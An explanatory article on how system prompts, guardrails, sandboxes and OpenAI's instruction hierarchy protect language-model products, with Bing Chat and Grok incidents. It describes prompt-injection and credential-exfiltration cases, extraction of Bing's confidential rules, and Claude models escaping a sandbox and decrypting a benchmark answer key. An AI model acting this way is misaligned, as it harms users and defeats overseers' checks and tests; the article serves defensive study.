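# System prompts, guardrails and sandboxes: how the safeguards around language models developed and what each protects against

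## The three kinds of safeguard and the threats they answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies that build products on such models (deployers) use three kinds of safeguard. The system prompt is text that the deployer places before the conversation to tell the model its role and rules. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can block or flag the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach.

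Safety training, which changes the model itself, underlies all three safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions more closely than the original GPT-3 did, and its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes models of this kind as less likely to produce harmful or incorrect output. Training does not eliminate such output, so deployers add the other safeguards to deal with what remains.

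### One sequence of text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Developers using the early GPT models sent a single block of unstructured text. When OpenAI opened its chat models to developers in 2023, it let them send a list of messages instead, but OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* states that "under the hood" the server still renders the list as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and according to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* the sequence opens with a system message. OpenAI trained the model on those markers, so the model has learned what they usually mean, but no separate mechanism stops text in one part from overriding text in another.

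*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. For nearly thirty years attackers have typed database commands into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the user's input to the database in a way that guarantees the database will never treat it as a command. A language model offers no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the model through its input, often inside a document or web page, and redirect it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody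 will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed the database problem.

Developers can still label text by rank. OpenAI's current interface gives every item in the prompt one of four roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Models learn through training to follow this order (OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", covered in its own section below), and they do so most of the time.

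### The path of one request

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. The clearest public account of an agent is *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which covers Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. Suppose a user asks such an agent to update a project for the new version of a software library whose release notes are on the web.

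The program around the model first assembles the prompt. In Codex, the prompt starts with a system message, a list of available tools and the deployer's instructions, followed by a description of the agent's permissions, some details of the working folder and finally the user's request. A guardrail can then inspect the request. Many guardrails are classifiers, models that score a text or an action for a category such as "harmful".

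The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a tool, written in a form that software can execute. In the example, the call requests the release notes. The surrounding program, not the model, carries out the call, so a guardrail called an action check can examine the proposed action before it runs. If the action runs in a sandbox, the sandbox limits what it can access or change. An egress control, a rule enforced outside the model, determines which network destinations the action can contact or which requests it can send.

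Next the program appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The release notes, written by a stranger, are now in the same sequence as the deployer's rules. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, class the system prompt and the user's message as trusted and tool results as untrusted, and trace prompt injection to the lack of isolation between them. A deployer can scan the result before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes proxies that can do this for the company's agents, and suggests that a small, fast model is enough to do the scanning. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message for the user, which an output guardrail can also check.

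The Codex prompt, in Bolin's account, includes a description of the sandbox, but deleting it would only leave the agent less informed and would not change the sandbox's limits. The sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex supplies, but not to tools the user connects from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents by where the trouble starts: with the user, with the model, or with an outside attacker.

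User misuse includes malicious acts, such as asking for help with a crime, and careless ones, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. It also includes jailbreaks, which are user inputs that get a model to produce what its rules forbid. Deployers have not always predicted misuse well. By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found people using the model to write spam for dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. The company had capped the length of generated text because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles, but a pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on policy violations.

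Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. One model identified the benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answer key. In Anthropic's experience, stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". This is a particular problem for the system prompt, since a written rule covers only what its writer foresaw.

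Outside attackers use prompt injection against the model and ordinary hacking against the software around it. A common aim is exfiltration, which means sending data out of a system without authorisation.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divides the threats differently. It groups jailbreaks and injected documents together as external threats, with separate categories for flaws inside the agent and for failures that arise as it interacts with tools, people and other agents. Anthropic's division seems more useful for choosing safeguards. An agent is supposed to follow instructions from its user but not from a web page, so a guardrail can treat any command in a retrieved page as suspicious, but cannot do that with the user's own message.

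In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary steps, the prompt included instructions to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Although the attacker was an outsider to the agent, the instructions came from its user, so a classifier looking for something out of place had nothing to detect.

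### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked in that exercise, either a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or an egress control that blocked the upload. More generally, the company distinguishes system prompts, classifiers and training, which influence how an agent tends to behave, from sandboxes and egress controls, which limit what it can do.

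Safeguards that work on a model's tendencies can work very well and still let some attacks through. Their performance is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim in a given test. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 0.1% against Claude Opus 4.7 for single attempts, and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Repetition alone would produce some increase, so an attacker who can keep trying needs patience more than skill. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

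Limits on what a system can reach work regardless of who or what causes the problem. If a password never enters the sandbox, a careless user, an over-eager model and a hidden instruction will all fail to extract it from there. This is why David C advises designers to put more weight on fixed, non-AI limits on a system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between two developers that while a model is processing a party's information, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the tools one would give a stranger. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, find that much of the recent research is also moving away from relying on prompt instructions alone and towards boundaries that the system's structure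 enforces.

Sandboxes are not enough on their own, for three reasons. First, they don't prevent harm that consists of words. If a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, the harm is in the reply, which the sandbox lets out through a permitted route. Second, attackers can exploit the connections a sandbox permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's servers because it cannot run without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The egress control let the data through because the address was approved. Third, a tight sandbox makes an agent less useful. Code that Claude runs for the claude.ai website stays in a temporary container on Anthropic's machines, which is safe for the user's files mainly because the agent cannot work on them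 there.

Guardrails fall on both sides of Anthropic's distinction. An action check that refuses every payment above a fixed amount sets a limit on what the agent can do. A check that uses a second model to assess whether a payment looks reasonable is also outside the main model, but it will sometimes be wrong.

How far one layer can stand in for another depends partly on how the layers are defined. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The result depends heavily on how Chu separates the layers, and it applies only to detection. The egress control in the phishing exercise would have refused the connection without needing to detect anything. Containment can therefore make up for a missed detection elsewhere,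 but it has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Defences that controlled execution could enforce strict limits on actions, but they often used up to three times as much computation as an unprotected agent or refused so early that complex tasks became impossible. Text filters used little computation but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

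### A short timeline

The dates of these safeguards don't fit a history in which deployers first wrote rules, then added filters because models broke the rules, and then built sandboxes because agents got past the filters.

- 25 March 2021: OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes a content filter, already in use, that labels text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The company had set it cautiously and accepted more false positives, meaning harmless texts or actions that a guardrail blocks or flags.
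- July 2021: Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe a sandbox for running programs written by Codex, then the name of a model and not of an agent. It cut off all network connections except those needed to control the experiment.
- 18 November 2021: OpenAI drops the waiting list for GPT-3. OpenAI (2021) credits its progress with safeguards, including the free content filter, review of applications before launch and monitoring for misuse.
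- 10 August 2022: OpenAI releases its Moderation endpoint, as SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that day. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* offers it to developers as an alternative to building classifiers of their own. The term "prompt injection" also dates from 2022.
- 1 March 2023: OpenAI opens its chat models to developers, with the message format that gives the system prompt a labelled place. The programmer Willison (2023) noted the launch on his blog the same day.
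- 23 March 2023: OpenAI announces plugins for ChatGPT, which Willison (2023) saw as turning it from an interface to a model into a general-purpose tool. New Atlas describes a Python interpreter for ChatGPT that runs in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment".
- April 2025: OpenAI launches Codex CLI, which brings the agent, and the need to contain it, to the user's own computer.

So the text filter and the first of these sandboxes both came about two years before the labelled system prompt. The ladder is still partly right. Developers were already steering GPT-3 with written examples and prompts in 2021, and the labelled system prompt gave the deployer's rules a reserved place in March 2023. The 2021 sandbox was a research tool that protected OpenAI's own machines from untested programs. Sandboxes began to matter to ordinary users only once products ran code on their behalf.

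Most older safeguards have stayed in use as new ones were added. For example, gVisor, the isolation software at the core of OpenAI's 2021 sandbox, also isolates the code that Claude runs for claude.ai users. Human review is the exception. In March 2021, OpenAI reviewed every application built on GPT-3 and approved only those it judged responsible. When it opened its chat models to developers two years later, it stopped reviewing applications before launch, citing improved automated monitoring.

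## Bing Chat and Grok: rules in the system prompt

An experiment at Anthropic was a forerunner of the system prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a prompt alone could turn a model trained only to predict text into a usable assistant.

### Fourteen invented conversations

The prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before the team had built any of its tests. It gave examples of good behaviour instead of rules, and none of the examples showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

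The team placed this text in front of the input to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). For the main test, they wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and divided them into helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and miscellaneous groups. They scored each reply *a* to a question *q* by log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much the question raises the probability of the reply. This score works better than raw probability when the two replies differ greatly in length.

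With the prompt, the models favoured the better reply more often, and larger models improved more. Harmlessness scores also rose, although the prompt contained no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request. The researchers also had the models continue 1,000 text snippets, half of them toxic, and measured the toxicity of the results with an automated detector. Toxicity rose with model size when the prompt was absent, but tended to fall with model size when it was present. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code and the two largest models better at it.

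These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers wrote the main test themselves and did not try to separate good conduct from general ability. In about 6,000 comparisons by paid raters, the full prompt did better than a prompt with a single conversation. The raters never saw a model with no prompt, because it would probably not have kept to a dialogue format. Askell and colleagues also note that methods designed to reduce toxicity can reduce it much further.

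The paper explains how prompting differs from training. A language model assigns a probability P(X) to any text X. Prompting the model with a text C leaves the model unchanged and gives P(X|C), the probability of X given C, whereas training on C changes P(X) itself. Suppose C is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt will assign a probability close to 1 to 64 coming next. A model trained on the list will not assign 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it will continue the sequence once someone starts counting.

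The researchers then combined the two approaches in a method they called context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original predicted with it. The training minimises D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)), which measures how far the predictions of the copy, p_θ, are from those of the original, p₀, for text X and prompt C. The copy performed about as well on many of the tests without needing the 4,600 words in front of every conversation. Raters still preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. The drawback is that a deployer has to train the model again to change a distilled prompt, instead of editing a text file.

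Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a model might sound like an honest assistant without being honest about itself, for example by falsely implying that it could book a flight. Developers have since trained their models heavily to behave well, and their system prompts now consist mainly of written rules.

### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's description of the product's safeguards, *The new Bing* (2023), calls the system prompt a "metaprompt". For each message, Bing sent the model the metaprompt, the user's text, the recent conversation and the top search results.

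Microsoft did not intend users to see the metaprompt, but a user named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal it, and Willison (2023) was quoting from it by 9 February, two days after the launch. The rules identified the chatbot as "Bing Search", not an assistant, and allowed it to introduce itself only at the start of a conversation. They forbade jokes, poems and other creative writing for influential politicians, activists and heads of state. They also barred the chatbot from disclosing its internal name, "Sydney", and required it to turn down anyone who asked to see or change the rules, because these were "confidential and permanent".

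Microsoft soon confirmed that the rules were genuine. BGR reported that its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, described them as "part of an evolving list of controls" and said Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project. The leak was embarrassing but seems to have done little direct damage, since the quoted rules mostly concerned manners and scope and contained no passwords.

The chatbot's behaviour in long conversations was a bigger problem. Prakash (2023) describes an exchange, first reported by the Washington Post, in which Bing wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. When Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien tested it, the chatbot began complaining about past news coverage of itself, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*.

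Microsoft reviewed the first week of testing in a post from its series *The new Bing & Edge*. It had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft's explanation was that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone.

The second explanation fits Anthropic's 2021 experiment, in which 14 polite conversations at the start of the input were enough to make a model continue politely. As a hostile chat gets longer, the metaprompt stays the same length, so hostile text makes up more of what the model continues from. Bing's model and its training differed from Anthropic's, so this is only a plausible account of what happened.

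Before launch, Microsoft had its own experts try to provoke harmful replies from the chatbot. But the company had not fully anticipated that people would use a search engine for "social entertainment", and some chatted with it for two hours.

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, as Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023) reported. A turn was one question and one reply. A later post in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* series explains that after five turns Bing would ask the user to start a new topic, and that the old context had to be cleared "so the model won't get confused".

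The software around the model enforced this limit by counting the turns and ending the session. Unlike the rules in the metaprompt, the limit worked whether or not the model followed its instructions, and no message from the user could override it. Clearing the context also addressed both causes Microsoft had given, because the model no longer received earlier messages that might confuse it or set a bad tone.

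The five-turn limit was crude because it applied to friendly conversations as well as hostile ones and could not prevent a bad reply in the first five turns. Microsoft expected few people to mind, since most users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But within days it raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and it planned to raise the daily limit to 100, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

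By April, Microsoft was describing the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift" and listing it alongside the metaprompt and a set of classifiers. The classifiers checked search queries, chat messages and the model's replies. When one flagged something harmful, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

### Grok in 2025: who edits the prompt

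Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so a large audience soon sees the effects of a bad change to its instructions. This happened three times in 2025, and each time the problem originated inside xAI.

In the first case, a small one in February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had made the change thinking it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained.

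In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that experts reject. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that whoever made the change got around xAI's existing review process for such edits.

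xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and invited the public to comment on each change. In the same month Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorised edit was responsible for that as well.

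A worse incident followed on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added lines to the public version of the prompt instructing Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

xAI's own account puts the blame elsewhere. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to what Grok received. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. The times are consistent with other reports. Sixteen hours after the update would be 6 p.m. on the US east coast on 8 July, and it was around then that Grok's account called its earlier posts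 "an unacceptable error", in Czopek's chronology.

Two months after xAI promised openness, outsiders could not check the rest of the account. One of the instructions that xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the instruction. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison argued that the company should publish each new prompt automatically.

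The instructions may not have been the whole cause. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and some of the worst replies followed leading questions. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's training, partly on posts from X, had probably contributed too. One of them, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said a single sentence "can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. These causes are hard to separate because xAI removed the outdated code, published a new prompt and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, all within days.

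xAI also added a guardrail. While the posts were still coming down, Grok's account announced that the company had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. A check on finished posts can catch a bad reply whether it comes from the prompt, the training or a provocative user.

A required second approval might have stopped the February and May edits, provided nobody could bypass it. It would not necessarily have stopped the July failure, when a change to other software brought in old text. To catch that kind of failure, a company has to inspect the complete text that reaches the model and test the model with it before release.

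### Who publishes prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024. xAI's collection is still on GitHub, but the company seems to have stopped maintaining it. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had changed several other projects that month but had last updated the prompts on 18 November 2025.

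Anthropic's archive also has gaps. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that it covers the Claude website and mobile apps but not Claude Code or Claude Cowork. The public can therefore read the rules for the products that mostly produce text, but not the rules for the company's agents.

Even for the chat apps, the published text is incomplete. Claude Fable 5.1's published prompt does not mention a tool that lets it end abusive conversations. When Willison asked about the tool, the model's answer included detailed rules for using it and attributed them to extra sections that depend on which features are switched on. Models do not always describe their own prompts reliably, but rules that specific probably came from the input.

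### Role, tone and quick correction

The published system prompts are a good record of what deployers find them useful for. For *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes read all 29 versions that Anthropic had released at the time. The earliest covers Claude's identity, the date, its knowledge cutoff and how detailed its answers should be. The latest run to thousands of words and add product details, recent news, safety rules and advice on writing.

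Some of this is information the model could not get from training, such as today's date. Much of the rest is about how the model should write. The September 2026 prompt for Fable 5.1 includes instructions for Claude to keep answers short and avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which users had complained about. A classifier could reject a reply for its tone, but the model would still need instructions to write a better one.

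Developers can also change prompts quickly. Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new section that forbids reproducing song lyrics, poems and passages from books. Willison noticed that it appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubts that this was a coincidence. Anthropic can make such changes without releasing a new model, as it did when it updated the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 in January 2026, three months after the first version. This speed helped xAI undo its February edit, but it also let one employee's change in May affect users at once.

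The 2021 prompt consisted entirely of sample dialogues, and modern prompts still use them as illustrations. In one from the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises the character as Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and got nearly the same answer, including the axolotl. This is a weak test of whether the rule works on other characters, since the request was in the prompt word for word, but it suggests how closely a model can follow an example.

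Prompts of this kind can also depend on facts that the model cannot check. The rule on lyrics applies even to lyrics that users say are their own, and for older works Claude is supposed to rely on its own knowledge of the publication date rather than on what the user says. Real songwriters will presumably get some unnecessary refusals. A deployer may accept that for copyright, but the problem is more serious when the model cannot verify a user's claim to be an administrator.

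### Secrets and permissions

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gave the problem its own entry in 2025. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control.

A system prompt is a poor place for secrets because the model has to read it and may fail to follow an instruction, like Bing's, to keep it confidential. A password in the prompt is at risk from the moment the developer puts it there. Developers can protect it by storing it in a system that the model cannot read directly. Hiding the prompt's exact words would do little to keep the rules secret because, as OWASP points out, people can work out many of them by using the product and observing what it does.

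Permissions set in the prompt fail for a related reason. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt limits each customer to $5,000 in transfers a day. If the prompt is the only safeguard, the bank is relying on the model to apply the limit correctly in every conversation, including those with customers who try to talk it into an exception. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a larger transfer will fail regardless of what the customer knows about the limit or says to the chatbot. The sentence in the prompt then only helps the chatbot explain the limit politely.

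This is why OWASP considers the leak itself less of a problem than what the developer has put in the prompt. Bing's leaked rules on tone and identity gave an outsider little to exploit, but a leaked database password could let them into the database. For agents, OWASP recommends splitting up work that needs different levels of access, so that each agent has only the permissions its task requires.

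OWASP recommends that developers, wherever possible, rely on outside systems rather than system prompts to control a model's behaviour. That is sensible for payments and passwords, but it goes too far for role and tone. The prompt still seems to be the right tool there, because mistakes usually do little harm and no outside system does the job as well.

The 2026 edition of the list renamed the entry "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the entry now covers any text the developer does not show to users but that an attacker could get the model to repeat. The wider scope suits agents, whose input includes much more than the deployer's rules.

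Training such as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy can make a model more likely to follow its system prompt. OWASP warns that training cannot guarantee this and prefers an independent check on the model's output.

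## OpenAI's instruction hierarchy: training a model to rank its instructions

In April 2024, six researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to give the system prompt priority over everything that comes after it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), they argue that jailbreaks, prompt injections and system prompt leaks all arise because models often give a deployer's rules the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compare this to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. Operating systems have long prevented that by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers wanted models to learn something similar.

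OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks system messages first, user messages second and the results of tool calls, such as web pages, last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones ("aligned") and disregard it if it does not ("misaligned"). A model that disregarded every lower-ranked instruction would resist prompt injection, but it would also ignore users' requests.

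### A shop assistant

Suppose an online shop's assistant has a system prompt that limits it to helping customers with their orders. A customer asks when a parcel will arrive and asks for the answer in Spanish. The system prompt does not mention Spanish, but the request is compatible with it, so the assistant should look up the order and reply in Spanish.

The customer then asks for help with a history essay. The request is harmless, but Wallace and colleagues class unrelated requests as misaligned, along with those that openly oppose the rules. Their ideal model ignores a misaligned instruction if it can still do something useful, and refuses if it can't. The customer has asked for nothing else, so the assistant should decline. A real manager of the shop can lift the restriction by editing the system prompt, but a customer who claims to be the manager and lifts it in a user message has only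 a user's rank, so the assistant should still decline.

The assistant opens the courier's web page to check on the parcel. The page gives the delivery date, but an attacker has planted a command there to send the customer's address to an outsider. The assistant should report the date and ignore the command.

Some instructions on web pages are legitimate. The courier might tell visitors to follow a link for the latest delivery time, and under the proposal such a link counts as aligned. In training, however, the researchers simplified this by treating every instruction in a web page or other tool result as misaligned. This works for a shop assistant, which can do most of its job without following instructions on web pages, but less well for a coding agent, which may have to follow a project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly leave out tasks that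 depend on such instructions, which makes defences that suppress whatever the agent reads look better than they are.

### How OpenAI made the training examples

The researchers used language models to generate most of the examples. For aligned instructions, a model wrote a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers placed these parts at different ranks in the hierarchy and trained the target model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message.

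For misaligned instructions, OpenAI instead trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A model wrote system messages containing rules, such as a ban on legal advice, and then user messages designed to trick the model being trained into breaking them. Where no useful reply was possible, the model being trained learned to refuse.

Tasks such as summarising or translating a text needed different treatment, because no instruction inside the text should change the task. To get correct answers, the researchers added a system message ordering the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked anyway, and trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message. Anthropic had tried the same technique, called context distillation, on its 14 invented conversations in 2021.

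For web browsing, OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and is rewarded for the successful ones. The attacker inserted instructions into search results and was rewarded when they confused the target model. OpenAI then trained the target to answer as it would have without the inserted instructions.

The examples on secrecy taught the model to refuse to repeat its system message but to answer basic questions about it, such as whether it had a browser. In one example, a user asks what the first message of the chat was, and the model falsely replies that it was the user's own. This illustrates a drawback of training a model to act as if some text does not exist.

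Wallace and colleagues trained the model without examples of jailbreaks, injections through tools other than the browser, or attempts to extract passwords, so they could test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

### Results on GPT-3.5 Turbo

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples together with ordinary ones, and compared it with a copy trained only on the ordinary ones. The first model resisted attacks better on all the main tests, with the largest improvement, 63%, on system prompt extraction. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. General abilities stayed about the same. Explaining the ranking to the second model in its system message worked much less well than training.

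Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, probably because the model had become more likely to reject text that looks like an attack. The ranking may not explain the increase, because the researchers put the jailbreak in the system message in those tests. Instructions there had the highest rank, so a model that relied only on the ranking would have followed it.

Wariness would also explain some of the needless refusals. The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as often as the copy on most tests, but did worse on permissible questions about the system message and on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected little effect on ordinary use and were confident that more training data would solve the problem. They thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

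### Simple conflicts in 2025

An independent test the following year found that several leading models could not reliably apply the ranking even when nobody was attacking them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) took 100 everyday writing tasks and added pairs of contradictory rules, one in the system message and one in the user's. In one example, the system message requires at least ten sentences while the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. Other pairs concerned language, capital letters, word counts and keywords. Each task was tested with six kinds of conflict, and each pair was tested twice, with the rules swapped the second time. This made 1,200 cases, which a program could check automatically.

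The six models, all from 2024, followed a single rule 75–91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the user's rule contradicted the system's, they followed only the system's rule from 9.6% (Qwen) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time, with GPT-4o at 40.8% and Claude at 29.9%. Adding an instruction to the system message to always follow the system's rule raised GPT-4o's rate to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, still far below its rate without a conflict. Larger models were not consistently better. The models seldom mentioned the conflict.

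These figures are not attack success rates, because a user who wants a short blog post isn't attacking the system, and the score also counts replies that satisfied neither rule as failures. When GPT-4o pointed out the conflict, it followed the system's rule 48% of the time and the user's less than 1%, and satisfied neither in the rest. But a deployer may have good reason to insist on a format, for instance because other software has to read the reply, and the system messages of 2024 were unreliable for that purpose.

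### IH-Challenge

OpenAI published a new training set in March 2026. By then OpenAI's hierarchy had four levels, with developer instructions ranked below system instructions and above user instructions. The shop's rules would now normally be developer instructions, which rank below OpenAI's own.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the highest rank. Then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they have none. In the shop, the deployer's rule allows only replies about orders. The request for Spanish narrows these to Spanish replies about orders. The request for a history essay has no reply in common with those the deployer allows, so it leaves the set unchanged.

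Training a model to behave this way had proved difficult. A model may break a high-ranked rule because it ranks instructions badly or because the task is too hard for it, and training on hard tasks confuses the two causes. The right way to resolve a conflict can also be a matter of opinion, and if a second model grades the responses, the first may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. A model can also score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

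The new training set therefore uses tasks that would be easy without the conflicting instructions, such as including the word "kiwi" in a reply, writing valid JSON (a common data format) or keeping a PIN secret. A short program grades each reply. Some tasks penalize the model for refusing, for example when it withholds a password that it was told is not confidential.

The conflicting messages come from an attacking model without safety training. It writes a message, tests it on the target model and revises it based on whether the target passed, up to a fixed number of tries. The target then trains on the result. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacker always works against the latest version of the target.

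Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. Higher figures are better throughout the table.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System rule holds against a user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer rule holds against a user | 83% | 95% |
| System rule holds against a developer | 86% | 86% |
| Resists prompt injection (OpenAI's internal test) | 44% | 100% |
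| Resists prompt injection (CyberSecEval 2) | 88% | 91% |
| Wins chat comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score on prompt injection comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2 was much smaller. The results still show that the training carried over to other tasks, since most of the tests differed from the exercises with passwords and formats. The training did little harm to the model's performance in science and mathematics but made its chat replies somewhat less appealing.

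The work also supports the 2024 prediction that better data would reduce needless refusals. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalize refusal, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its average helpfulness score on safety-related requests was 61% instead of 77%.

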